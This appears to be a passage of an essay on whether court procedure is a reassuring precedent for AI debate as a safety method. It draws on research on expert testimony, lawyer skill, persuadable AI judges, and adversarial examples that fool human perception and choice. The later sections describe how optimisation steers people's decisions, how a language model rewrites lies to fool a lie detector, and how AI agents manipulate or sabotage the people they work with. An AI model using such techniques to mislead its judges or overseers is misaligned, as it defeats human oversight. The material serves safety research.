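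Opposing experts had a less encouraging effect. Kovera and Lora Levett gave mock jurors written versions of a trial that varied the quality of the defence expert's research. In some versions, a prosecution expert also testified, and sometimes explained what was wrong with the defence expert's methods. Jurors who heard from the prosecution expert convicted more often, whether the defence expert's research was sound or not. They became sceptical of both experts but no better at telling good research from bad.

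Other experiments suggest that opposing experts can be more helpful. Kovera describes one in which jurors became more discerning after the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show them each flaw and why it undermined the conclusion. In a mock sexual-assault trial with 155 participants, a defence expert who explained the limits of hair comparison increased the number of not-guilty verdicts, whereas the judge's instructions made no difference. However, the hair evidence was always invalid, so general suspicion would have had the same effect as discernment.

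Salerno and colleagues had one expert rely on strong research and the other on weak research, which made the two easier to distinguish. All the mock jurors heard cross-examination about matters such as the experts' credentials, and half also heard about the flaws in the weaker research. Those who heard about the flaws were more likely to side with the stronger expert.

Deliberation complicated this. The more the jurors who favoured the stronger expert talked about things like credentials rather than the research, the more likely their group was to reach the right verdict. The right side won partly through arguments that Brewer would consider worthless. An honest debater might also find that giving the real reason for a true answer isn't the most effective way to defend it.

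Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, compared people who were more and less able to solve a set of problems, and let both groups hear from competing experts. With competition alone, the less able people still made worse decisions than the others. Most of the difference disappeared when the experimenters added penalties for lying or a chance that someone would verify what the experts said. Courts have both to some extent, so competition between experts may contribute less to courts' success with expert testimony than it appears to.

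### Invalid forensic testimony

Experiments can show what people miss, but not what happens in real cases. Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, studied the trials of convicted people whom DNA tests later cleared. They identified 156 whose trials included testimony from forensic analysts, and found transcripts for 137. In 82 of those 137 trials (60%), an analyst called by the prosecution gave invalid testimony, meaning conclusions that misstated the scientific data or had no data behind them.

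Much of the testimony concerned blood groups or hairs compared under a microscope. In a rape case, for example, the victim's own blood-group substances might account for everything in a sample, in which case the test provides no information about the attacker. Some analysts nevertheless told jurors that the defendant was among the small percentage of men who could have left the sample. A juror who doesn't know that one person's blood group can mask another's has no reason to doubt the percentage.

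Nor were a few bad analysts responsible. The Death Penalty Information Center notes that 72 of them gave such testimony.

The adversarial process did little to stop analysts' invalid claims. Garrett and Neufeld found that defence lawyers rarely cross-examined analysts about these claims and rarely obtained experts of their own. In the few cases where the defence did challenge the science, trial judges seldom intervened.

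We can't use these figures to estimate how common invalid testimony is in trials generally, because Garrett and Neufeld chose cases that had gone wrong. The testimony also may not have caused the convictions, since juries usually had other evidence. Most of these trials had no opposing expert, so they can't show how well a competent one would have done. Another blood-group specialist could have explained the masking problem in a few minutes.

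This is somewhat encouraging for debate, where two copies of the same model would be better matched than a crime laboratory and a defence lawyer with no scientist to consult. But the second copy would still have to make the judge understand the error, and Kovera's results suggest this can be difficult even when the error is basic.

### How courts have responded

From the 1920s, many American courts followed *Frye v. United States*, which admitted scientific evidence if the relevant scientists generally accepted it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made federal trial judges gatekeepers who had to decide whether the science was reliable and relevant. The Court suggested that they consider whether some observation could prove a theory wrong, how often the method gives wrong results, and whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it. The Court relied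 on jury instructions, cross-examination and opposing evidence to deal with any unreliable evidence that judges admitted.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires that an expert's knowledge help the fact-finder and that the testimony rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. An amendment that took effect in December 2023 states that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. It also states that the expert's opinion must reflect a reliable application of the methods to the case. Many courts had been leaving these questions to jurors.

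Gatekeeping depends on trial judges being able to recognise good science, and Dillon describes a survey of 400 state judges that casts doubt on this. Though 88% thought falsifiability a useful test, only 6% clearly understood it. One judge seemed to confuse it with fabrication and would have wanted "to know if the evidence was falsified". Similarly, 91% thought error rates useful, but only 4% clearly understood the concept. Dillon also reviews research on whether *Daubert* kept more experts out of court. Exclusions rose for a few years and then fell back, and most studies find little lasting change. The 2023 amendment clarifies what trial judges should require of an expert, but it doesn't give them the skill to assess whether the expert meets those requirements.

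Cheng and colleagues think gatekeeping is a mistake. They want courts to ask the fact-finder what the relevant community of experts believes instead of who is right about the science. The first question is much easier for a layperson to answer, but this approach fails when the experts are divided or no established field exists.

Rule 706 also lets trial judges appoint an expert who works for neither side, but they seldom do. *Epistemic Exceptionalism* (2019) attributes this partly to overconfidence, because judges who don't realise they need technical help won't ask for it. Neutral experts may also have a drawback, since jurors in an experiment Dillon cites paid closer attention to opposing experts than to a court-appointed one.

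With concurrent evidence, a procedure that Australian courts did much to develop, the experts testify together. They usually meet beforehand and list the points on which they agree and disagree. At the hearing, the trial judge leads a discussion in which the experts can question each other directly. Courts use it mainly where a judge decides the facts without a jury. It resembles AI debate more than the other procedures do, because two equally knowledgeable people narrow their disagreement in front of someone who knows less. But the experts are supposed to concede points they can't honestly defend, whereas a debater training only to win gains nothing from a concession unless the judge rewards it.

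Brewer and Dillon would go further and put scientific expertise inside the court. Brewer suggests fact-finders with scientific training as well as legal authority, and Dillon proposes a permanent staff of scientists who would decide some technical matters before trial. These proposals may be the surest remedy because they would shrink the gap in knowledge between speaker and listener. But they rely on there being people who already know as much as the witness. Only another AI system would know as much as a superhuman debater, and the court would then face Brewer's regress, since it would need a way to establish that this system was trustworthy.

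### A gap in knowledge only

An expert witness has spent years on a subject that jurors have never studied, but his mind is otherwise much like theirs, with a human memory and human biases. He persuades people in familiar ways, with impressive credentials, technical language and a confident manner. Like jurors, experts can be influenced by things that have no bearing on the truth. Saks (2023) mentions an experiment in which researchers paid 108 forensic experts to review the same case files. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to rate offenders as more dangerous than those who believed they were working for the defence.

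The failures of expert testimony therefore provide little evidence that unfamiliar exploits exist. Each one described here has an ordinary explanation that another specialist could give, even if the jurors wouldn't follow it. The debate experiments with science fiction stories have the same limit.

But expert testimony also makes courts a less reassuring precedent. Jurors often miss elementary flaws in it, and when an opponent points these out, jurors may only come to doubt both sides. If a gap in knowledge can cause this much trouble between humans, a debater might mislead a judge just by knowing more than the judge can check, without any superhuman tricks.

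## How much a better lawyer changes the outcome

Opposing lawyers are often unequal. One may be more experienced or better prepared, although both have ordinary human minds. If results depend heavily on which lawyer someone gets, skill can move decisions a long way even under shared cognition. A small effect would mean that courts are fairly resistant to skill, at least within the human range.

### Why chance has to pick the lawyer

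We can't tell from lawyers' win rates whether the lawyers were more skilled or had stronger cases. Clients with strong cases may seek out the best lawyers, who can also turn down cases they expect to lose. Abrams and Yoon (2007) point out in *The Luck of the Draw* that the bias could also run the other way, because the best lawyers may attract the hardest cases. Researchers can adjust for things like the charges and the defendant's criminal record, but lawyers and clients know much more about a case than court records show.

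Researchers can measure how much a lawyer affects the outcome by studying courts that assign lawyers at random. Each lawyer then gets about the same mix of strong and weak cases, so any large difference in results must come from the lawyers.

### Murder defendants in Philadelphia

Most murder defendants in Philadelphia can't afford a lawyer, so the county pays for one. From April 1993, the court sent every fifth such defendant to the local public defender, a nonprofit organisation with salaried lawyers. Judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. A clerk tracked the rotation in a log book, which left little room to steer a case to a particular lawyer. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) used this rotation to study 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

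Many defendants later changed lawyers. By the formal arraignment, an early court hearing, only 59.2% of those first assigned to the public defender still had one, while 15.5% of the others had switched to one. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared defendants by their first assignment, which was effectively random, and scaled up the difference to account for the switching.

Of the defendants first assigned to appointed lawyers, 26.2% received a life sentence, compared with 19.5% of those first assigned to the public defender, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. But the assignment changed who represented the defendant in only about 44% of cases (59.2 minus 15.5), so actually having a public defender reduced the chance of a life sentence by about 15 points (6.7 ÷ 0.44). After adjusting for age, charges and criminal record, Anderson and Heaton estimate a reduction of 16 points, or 62%. Public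 defenders also reduced their clients' expected time in prison by 24%.

They also report a 19% reduction in murder convictions, but this result is less certain. Without the adjustments, the estimate is half as large and could easily be due to chance. Even the adjusted estimate fails a stricter test that accounts for the number of outcomes they examined. Public defenders made no clear difference to whether a client was found guilty of at least one charge.

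Anderson and Heaton also analysed the same cases using the method of most earlier researchers, comparing defendants by the lawyer they ended up with and adjusting for recorded differences. The effect on life sentences shrank to 5 points and the effect on murder convictions disappeared. Older studies that found little difference between types of lawyer may have missed real effects because they used this method.

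Interviews with local judges and lawyers suggested why the public defenders did better. They worked in pairs, with investigators and their own budget for expert witnesses. The county paid appointed lawyers a flat $1,333 to prepare a case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day in court. They earned more if they went to trial, but not if they spent more time preparing. One appointed lawyer thought that time with the client was "highly overrated".

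Public defenders' clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty. Anderson and Heaton interpret this as public defenders persuading more clients to plead guilty to lesser charges, which spared them a life sentence. If they are right, the persuasion that mattered most in Philadelphia may have been aimed at defendants, who had to trust their lawyers enough to take the deal.

### Smaller differences elsewhere

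The Philadelphia study compared a well-organised office with lawyers who had little financial reason to prepare. The public defender's office in Las Vegas assigns felony cases at random among its lawyers, so Abrams and Yoon could compare lawyers with the same employer. They studied 76 lawyers and 11,866 cases from 2003 to 2005. Defendants whose lawyers were at the 90th percentile of ability were 14 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those whose lawyers were at the 10th. Their expected sentences were 1.2 months shorter, against an average of about seven months.

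A lawyer with ten years in the office obtained sentences 17% shorter than a lawyer in her first year there. Law school ranking made no detectable difference. *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment* (Abrams and Yoon, 2008) reports that adding the lawyer's identity to the characteristics of the case and the defendant doubles the explained variation in sentences. The records capture only some of the facts of each case, so this doesn't mean the lawyer matters as much as the facts.

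In *Make or Buy?*, Shem-Tov compared people in San Francisco who were charged in the same case but had different kinds of lawyer. Much of the evidence would have been the same for each of them. Public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22% and the length of sentences by 10%. Anderson and Heaton cite a study by Radha Iyengar of US federal courts, where appointed lawyers are paid by the hour. It found that public defenders' clients got sentences about 16% shorter.

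*Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026) covers 180 court-appointed lawyers and 20,895 minor criminal charges in the Texas county that includes Austin. Prosecutors or courts dropped about half the charges. Moving from a lawyer at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th raised the chance of a dismissal by 6 percentage points. The better lawyers tended to have less experience, the reverse of the pattern in Las Vegas, and were less likely to have attended a top law school.

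A good lawyer also raised dismissal rates about twice as much for Black defendants as for White ones. Mikdash and colleagues found that this difference came from legally ambiguous cases, and they think it reflects lawyers' skill in pretrial work, such as dealing with prosecutors.

All these studies found that the lawyer matters, but the Philadelphia study is a poor guide to how much. The fee system there gave one group of lawyers little reason to prepare, so the study partly measures the effect of that incentive.

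### When the offer of a lawyer didn't help

In a trial published in 2012, James Greiner and Cassandra Pattanayak tested whether people do better when they are offered a lawyer. They worked with a legal-aid office run by Harvard law students, which represented people in disputes over unemployment benefits in Massachusetts. They chose at random which of 207 people would get an offer of representation. Of those who got one, 76% won, compared with 72% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The offer also delayed decisions by about two weeks, which matters to someone with no income.

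Representation may still have been useful. Some people who weren't offered it found help elsewhere, and a study of this size could miss a modest benefit. The officials who decided these cases also questioned people themselves, so they could bring out much of what a lawyer would have raised.

Greiner, Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy ran two more trials with Massachusetts tenants facing eviction. Everyone could get limited help, such as with forms, and some were also offered full representation. In one court, about two-thirds of the tenants with that offer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. In the other court, the offer made no significant difference. The two trials had different lawyers, courts and ways of choosing clients, so it is hard to know which of these caused the different results.

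How much a lawyer helps therefore seems to depend heavily on the forum. A decision-maker who asks good questions may reduce the advantage of having a skilled advocate. In debate, an active judge might similarly rely less on what the debaters choose to mention, although judges can only ask about what occurs to them.

### Persuasion and the rest of a lawyer's work

A lawyer can win without being good at persuading a fact-finder, for example by finding a witness, negotiating a good plea bargain or knowing that the other side has missed a deadline. Debaters do few of these things, so the studies are relevant to debate only insofar as they measure persuasion.

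The legal scholar Marc Galanter gave the classic account of these other advantages in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). He distinguished repeat players, such as insurance companies and prosecutors, from one-shotters, such as an injured driver or someone accused of a crime. A repeat player has seen many similar cases and can draft its contracts with the next dispute in mind. It employs specialists and knows the court's staff. It can also accept losing one case to do better over the series, for example by settling cases that might set a bad precedent and fighting those likely to set a good one. A one-shotter with everything at stake in a single case can't do this. Galanter thought that better lawyers would help one-shotters but wouldn't remove these advantages.

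A debater trained by self-play would also be a repeat player, because it would argue many times before the same kind of judge and could learn what that judge rewards. Its opponent would have had the same practice, so the judge might be the only newcomer, whereas Galanter was concerned with an imbalance between the litigants.

The random-assignment studies can't separate the effect of persuasion from that of a lawyer's other work. Anderson and Heaton explain that in Philadelphia, public defenders' clients pleaded guilty more often, but the overall share found guilty of something was about the same, so those who went to trial must have been convicted less often. This could mean either that public defenders argued better in court or that they were better at choosing which cases to take to trial. Random assignment determines which lawyer a defendant gets, but the lawyer and client still decide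 whether to go to trial. Abrams and Yoon likewise think that plea bargaining explains part of the difference between lawyers in Las Vegas.

A study of the US Supreme Court comes closer to isolating the effect of argument. By the time lawyers speak there, the lower courts have settled most of the facts and both sides have submitted written arguments, so the lawyers have little left to do except persuade. Justice Harry Blackmun privately graded the lawyers who appeared before him, and in 2006 Timothy Johnson, Paul Wahlbeck and James Spriggs used his notes on cases argued between 1970 and 1994 to study how the justices voted. The justices were more likely to support the side whose lawyer had earned the better grade, even after the researchers controlled for ideology and other influences.

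But nobody assigned these lawyers at random, and a strong case can make its lawyer look good. Blackmun's grades probably reflected more than the merits of the case, because they tracked signs of quality such as experience before the Court. Experienced lawyers may also have had better cases, though, a problem that random assignment would solve. The evidence that does come from random assignment lacks even the fairly clean measure of persuasion that Blackmun's grades provide.

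### Four AI advocates and twenty judges

An experiment with AI models can have both. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in every case, which Suttle and Lillis took as a sign that competent lawyers could disagree about the answer.

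Four language models acted as advocates: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. For each trial, the researchers picked a case at random, gave each party an argument by a different advocate and shuffled the order. They then asked 20 AI judges to decide, which produced about 24,000 decisions in total. Some of the judges were the same model with more or less time to reason.

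The judges all saw the same facts, and the advocates couldn't find witnesses or negotiate. Advocates were assigned to parties at random, so an advocate who kept winning must have been better at arguing, at least in the judges' opinion.

Suttle and Lillis call the judge's tendency to side with the stronger advocate persuadability. If two advocates meet *n* times and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of those contests, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

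|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*.

This measure is the stronger advocate's win rate minus 50%. The score is 0.25 if the stronger advocate wins 75% of the time, and zero if advocacy has no effect on the judge.

Every judge was persuadable to some degree. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge, although the top of this range is closer to 70% in the detailed results. In the most unequal pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

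If the stronger advocate wins 63% of the time, swapping the two advocates changes a party's chance of winning by 26 percentage points on average, from 37% to 63%. If the stronger advocate wins 90% of the time, the swap changes it by 80 points. Both changes are larger than the 14-point difference between good and bad lawyers in Las Vegas, but the comparison isn't fair, because Abrams and Yoon changed the lawyer on only one side and most felony cases are presumably less finely balanced than a split appeal.

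### What a persuadable judge is responding to

A judge can have a low score without being good at resisting clever advocacy. OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano, with its reasoning set to the minimum, was one of the least persuadable judges. But when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, it changed its verdict 58% of the time. It apparently couldn't tell which argument was better, so the advocates' skill made little difference to its verdicts. When it read only an argument against its initial answer, it switched 82% of the time.

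Confusion seems less likely to explain the low scores of the larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When shown an argument for one side without their earlier answer, they changed their answers in only 7% to 19% of cases. Even so, reversing the order changed at least 11% of verdicts for every judge. Anyone using AI judges in debate should therefore look at more than one measure, since a judge that resists the stronger debater may just be confused.

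A judge *should* respond to a better legal argument, so some persuadability is desirable. To find out how much of the stronger advocates' advantage came from legal content, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. If weaker advocates lost because they missed important points, this should have helped them catch up. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but only slightly, and the drop was not statistically significant for any individual judge.

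They also had two of the advocates argue against themselves, with only one side given the summary. That side won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, winning 51% to 68% of the time. Content clearly has some effect, but the effects are small enough that style or structure could explain much of the difference between advocates.

The number of arguments also swayed some judges. Four versions of the Qwen model tended to favour whoever made more separate arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured whoever made fewer. An advocate who knew which model was judging could add or remove arguments to suit it without improving the case.

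Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to choose the more persuasive argument in each of 180 pairs. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs, when coin tosses would have produced agreement on about 90. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the AI judges did, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest, whereas the AI judges consistently did. The AI judges may have been responding to qualities that the graduates didn't notice or value. But the graduates agreed too rarely to be a reliable standard, so this difference is weak evidence for the objection to courts as a precedent.

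Nobody has a matching figure for human trial judges. Suttle (2026) says in *Judge Dread?* that we don't know whether AI judges are more or less persuadable than people in similar situations, and that finding out would require experiments on human judges. The Supreme Court study shows that argument quality and votes are correlated, but it doesn't have the same advocates argue both sides of the same case.

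Split decisions are also close cases by design. The quality of argument has more influence when the law leaves room for either answer than when the answer is plain. We therefore can't infer from the high win rates how often a skilled advocate would make a judge reject a clearly correct answer. We can't even infer how often a judge was wrong, because these cases have no agreed right answer.

### When both debaters are equally strong

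If the debaters are copies of the same model, the dangers of unequal skill might cancel out. Suppose the right side wins 80% of the time when the advocates are equally good (odds of 4 to 1), and a strong advocate beats a weak one 90% of the time when the merits are even (odds of 9 to 1). If we combine merits and skill by multiplying odds, as chess ratings do for players' strengths, a weak advocate defending the right side against a strong one has odds of 4 to 9 and wins only 31% of the time. If both sides have the strong advocate's skill, the right side wins 80% of the time again.

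The optimistic reading of the evidence on lawyers is that, although unequal skill can badly distort decisions, two highly skilled debaters wouldn't necessarily mislead a judge.

The calculation assumes, however, that the merits matter as much between two brilliant advocates as between two mediocre ones. The studies of lawyers can't test this, because they compare outcomes when one side's lawyer is better or worse, not when both sides' lawyers improve together. Two brilliant debaters might each argue so well that a weak judge could no longer tell which was right, and the right side's chance of winning would fall from 80% towards 50%. Similarly, the mock jurors who heard opposing experts came to doubt both. If skill helps more in defending a falsehood than in exposing one, the right side could do worse than chance. Or skill might favour the truth, as Irving and colleagues hoped, if it improves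 debaters' ability to expose lies more than their ability to tell them.

The lawyers in these studies had all qualified to practise, and a superhuman debater could differ from any of them by much more than they differ from each other. To learn what happens as both sides improve, researchers need questions with known answers and debaters whose skill they can raise together. AI experiments, unlike courts, can provide both.

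## Adversarial examples that fool people

The objection to courts as a precedent also depends on human judgment having weaknesses that no person has discovered but a much more capable debater could find. Some of the most direct evidence comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered by optimisation so that a perceiver or decision-maker gets them wrong.

It is easy to confuse three claims that this research might support:

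- People make errors that others can exploit.
- Optimisation can find errors that people would have missed.
- Errors found by optimisation survive slow, reasoned judgment.

The experiments on anchoring and hindsight already show that people make exploitable errors, but an unfamiliar exploit has to be one that people would have missed. It also has to still work after some reflection, because a debate judge can reread the arguments before deciding.

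### How to make an adversarial example

An image classifier computes the probability that a picture shows a cat, a dog or anything else on a fixed list. The picture consists of numbers from 0 to 255, which give the amount of red, green and blue in each pixel. A small change to one number slightly changes the probabilities. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to exploit this.

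Suppose we want the classifier to label a cat as a dog. The classifier is a mathematical function, so we can calculate how a small change to each number would affect the probability of "dog". This list of effects is the gradient. We nudge every number in the direction that makes "dog" more probable, recalculate the gradient for the new picture, and repeat. In symbols, we start with a picture *X* and look for an altered picture *X*′ that minimises

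−log P(dog | *X*′)

while no number in *X*′ differs from the original by more than a limit, *ε*. If *ε* is small, the picture still looks like a cat to us. But a picture contains well over a hundred thousand of these numbers, and tiny changes that all push the same way can add up to a confident "dog".

Nobody can calculate a gradient for the human brain. Attackers have the same problem with computer models whose workings are secret, and they often get around it by building adversarial examples on a different model. An example built on one model often fools others, even if they have a different design or learned from different pictures. A likely reason is that models trained on photographs rely on some of the same statistical patterns, so disturbing a pattern affects every model that uses it. An example that fools five models at once is more likely to fool a sixth. If human vision relies on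 some of these patterns too, an example that fools enough models might also fool a person.

### Pictures seen for a fraction of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested on 38 people whether pictures altered to fool neural networks also fool humans. They designed the alterations to fool ten networks at once, and added a layer to the networks that blurred pictures roughly as the eye does. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns. People then pressed a button to say which of two things they had seen, such as a cat or a dog. The alterations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels out of 255, which was noticeable on the screen but left the animal recognisable.

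Any change to a picture might make it harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers also added the same pattern of changes upside down. The flipped pattern hardly affected the networks. People made more errors with the real adversarial pictures than with the controls, by about 4 to 9 percentage points according to Veerabadran and colleagues.

In another test, both answer choices were wrong. For example, people had to label a picture of an aeroplane as either a cat or a dog after the researchers had altered it towards "dog". They chose the targeted animal more often than chance would predict. This is better evidence than the extra errors, because a picture that was just harder to see wouldn't favour one wrong answer over the other.

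But the altered pictures generally didn't fool people who could look for as long as they liked. In the test with no right answer, the effect was clear in people's quickest responses but not in their slowest.

### Subtler changes and longer looks

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and made the changes smaller, between 2 and 16 levels. They ran three experiments with about 390 people in each. People saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given category. One experiment included questions such as which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat.

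People favoured the version that the networks rated as more cat-like. With a change of only 2 levels, they chose it 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that the researchers hadn't used to build the pictures rated that version as more cat-like 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with the size of the change but averaged only about 4 to 6 percentage points above chance in each experiment.

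This shows that unlimited time doesn't remove the influence altogether, but not that people with unlimited time make mistakes. Nobody thought the omelette was a cat, and people seldom mislabelled a single picture even when the change was 16 levels. The alteration affected their choices when the obvious content of the picture gave them no reason to prefer either version. A debate judge who finds two arguments equally good might be in a similar position, although experiments with pictures can't establish that.

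An earlier paper, *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often guess how a machine will label these images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* replied that the agreement between people and machines was weak, and that it fell almost to chance when experimenters controlled for factors such as the choice of labels and superficial cues like colour. The side-by-side experiments address part of this criticism. In the omelette experiment, people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on which category the researchers asked about, so they weren't just picking the picture that looked odd.

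### Networks that are harder to fool

Much larger effects came from better models of human vision. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks a network during training and teaches it to label the altered pictures correctly. The trained network no longer responds to much of the noise that misleads an ordinary one, so an attacker has to change more important features, many of which also seem to matter to people.

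The researchers recruited 119 people online, showed them altered pictures for 200 milliseconds each, and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Each picture consisted of 150,528 numbers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The researchers measured the size of an alteration by squaring the change to each number, adding the squares and taking the square root, and they limited the result to 30. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart by this measure. A change of 30 spread evenly would alter each number by about 20 levels out of 255 (30 ÷ √150,528 × 255).

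Random changes of this size don't normally stop people from recognising an animal. But when a robustly trained network guided the changes, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the changes were designed to make people see a particular animal, people reported that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Changes designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect, and neither did the more obvious method of blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal. The results were similar for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

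These results are strong evidence that optimisation can find weaknesses that people would have missed. Vision scientists had generally assumed that such small changes couldn't affect what people see. But the people who saw a different animal may not have been wrong. If a network has given a frog some of the features of a dog, "dog" might be a fair description of the picture. Elsayed and colleagues warned that anyone trying to fool people without a time limit would need a better standard of truth than what people say they see. Debate avoids this difficulty because rewording an argument doesn't change the right answer, so if the new wording alone reverses the verdict, one of the two verdicts must be wrong.

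It isn't clear how many of these weaknesses everyone shares. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes pictures intended to look different to different people. Whether judges share a weakness would matter for a panel.

### Steering choices instead of perception

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, applied the same idea to decisions. In their first experiment, a simple game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, a computer decided whether each square would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so neither was better overall. The aim was still to make people prefer one square, called the target. The method had three steps.

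1. The researchers took records of 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game. They trained a small neural network to imitate these people, by predicting each choice from the earlier choices and rewards.
2. They stopped training the imitator and had a second system practise on it. They rewarded the second system whenever the imitator chose the target square. This took hundreds of thousands of rounds of training, far more than they could have run with people.
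3. They tested the second system on 157 new people. The imitator followed each person's choices and supplied an estimate of what that person would do next, which the second system used to place the rewards.

The new players chose the target square 70% of the time. To see how the system did this, the researchers watched it play against the imitator. It typically began by rewarding the target square until the player settled on it. It then assigned the other square's rewards to moments when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so the player never saw them. If the player drifted away, the system briefly gave more rewards for the target.

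Some players tended to return to the target square after one disappointing try at the other. The system used this habit too, by placing a reward on the other square just after the player had left it. These tactics depended on how people in particular learn. A system trained against a standard learning algorithm got the human imitator to make the target choice only 58.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the system trained on the imitator itself.

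The second experiment tested self-control. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The researchers trained a system to choose when the rare symbols appeared, without changing how many there were. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The system had no information about how each person was doing, so it could exploit only tendencies that people share.

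The third experiment, a game of trust, came closest to testing a considered decision. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the partner could return any share of the total. A system trained to maximise its own earnings as the partner began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that made random repayments. The researchers also succeeded in training a system to make both players' earnings as equal as possible, so the method can steer people towards fair outcomes too.

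The experiments show that people have habits that a machine can learn to exploit from records of ordinary behaviour. This took very little machinery, since the models that imitated people had at most ten processing units. The experiments are weaker evidence that a machine can find exploits people would have missed, because building trust with small repayments and then keeping the money is a familiar confidence trick. Dezfouli and colleagues leave open how the systems' strategies relate to known cognitive biases.

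### Whether people could have found the same tricks

The game with two squares allows a fairer comparison, because people have also tried to beat it by hand. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the game and launched a competition between psychological intuition and mathematical models of choice. With 25 rewards for each square over 100 rounds, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the rewards, so nobody could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

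*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) reports that the model-based approach was the most successful. But in *Behind RaCaS*, one team of entrants says it beat every other entry with a "very simple" idea. The team made the favoured option's rewards follow a regular pattern that they expected to attract people, and reports that people chose that option 69.8% of the time. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they rank different kinds of entry. The team's intuition did about as well as the trained system, which reached 70% with different participants. In a game this simple, optimisation may find little that a clever person couldn't think of.

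Machines may have more of an advantage in richer settings. *Learning to Lie* (2025) tested 25 teams of people who worked with an AI agent over many rounds. In the last 15 rounds, the agent worked against its team. It planned its attacks on 12 teams using a model of human behaviour based on psychological theory, and its attacks on the other 13 using a model learned from data. Only the attacks based on the learned model lowered scores significantly, and they lowered them more than the theory-based attacks did. This suggests that the data contained something the theory had missed, but 25 teams is a small sample, and a better theory might have closed the gap.

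### From pictures to arguments

Debaters mostly use words, and the method for pictures doesn't transfer neatly to them, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a word entirely. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) notes that replacing words by following a gradient tends to produce nonsense, which a human judge would notice at once. Using a language model to help choose the replacements gives much more readable text that still fools other models, so an attack on an AI judge could look like ordinary prose.

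Language models can also rewrite whole statements. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and a language model rewrote false statements so that an automated lie detector would accept them as true. The model succeeded with 90.6% of the lies and people with 52.7%. Some of the model's success came from paraphrasing alone, which got 35.4% of the lies past the detector. When instructed to fool the detector, the model succeeded with 53.8% on the first attempt.

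This is good evidence that a machine can find another machine's weaknesses more effectively than people can, but only indirect evidence about human judges. The study mentions human judges as a possible extension of the design. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) had already suggested having people rewrite statements to mislead other people and comparing the results with machines' attempts. The comparison would help separate the tricks any good liar knows from those only a machine finds.

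Experiments on manipulation do use human targets. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial in which AI agents tried to influence 233 people's decisions about things like purchases and personal conflicts. The agents swayed people significantly, and agents given only a manipulative goal could be as effective as agents given established psychological strategies. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which describes most of these strategies, so the agents given only a goal need not have discovered new ones.

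The evidence for the three claims is therefore very uneven. People plainly make errors that can be exploited. Optimisation has found errors in vision, and perhaps in some kinds of decision, that people would have missed. But there is almost no evidence that such errors persist when people reason slowly about an argument.

### Hurried and outmatched judges

Someone who trusts debate could reasonably dismiss most of these experiments. The large effects on perception involved pictures that people saw for less than a second, and the effects were tiny when people had unlimited time. The choices between squares were quick and worth a cent each. A judge who reads two arguments about a question that matters, and can reread them, is doing something quite different.

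But debate judges may be hurried too. Training a debater could require many verdicts, and developers who pay people for them will want them quickly. Dezfouli and colleagues trained against an imitation of people because real people were too slow. Developers might likewise train debaters against a model of human approval, which would have its own weaknesses.

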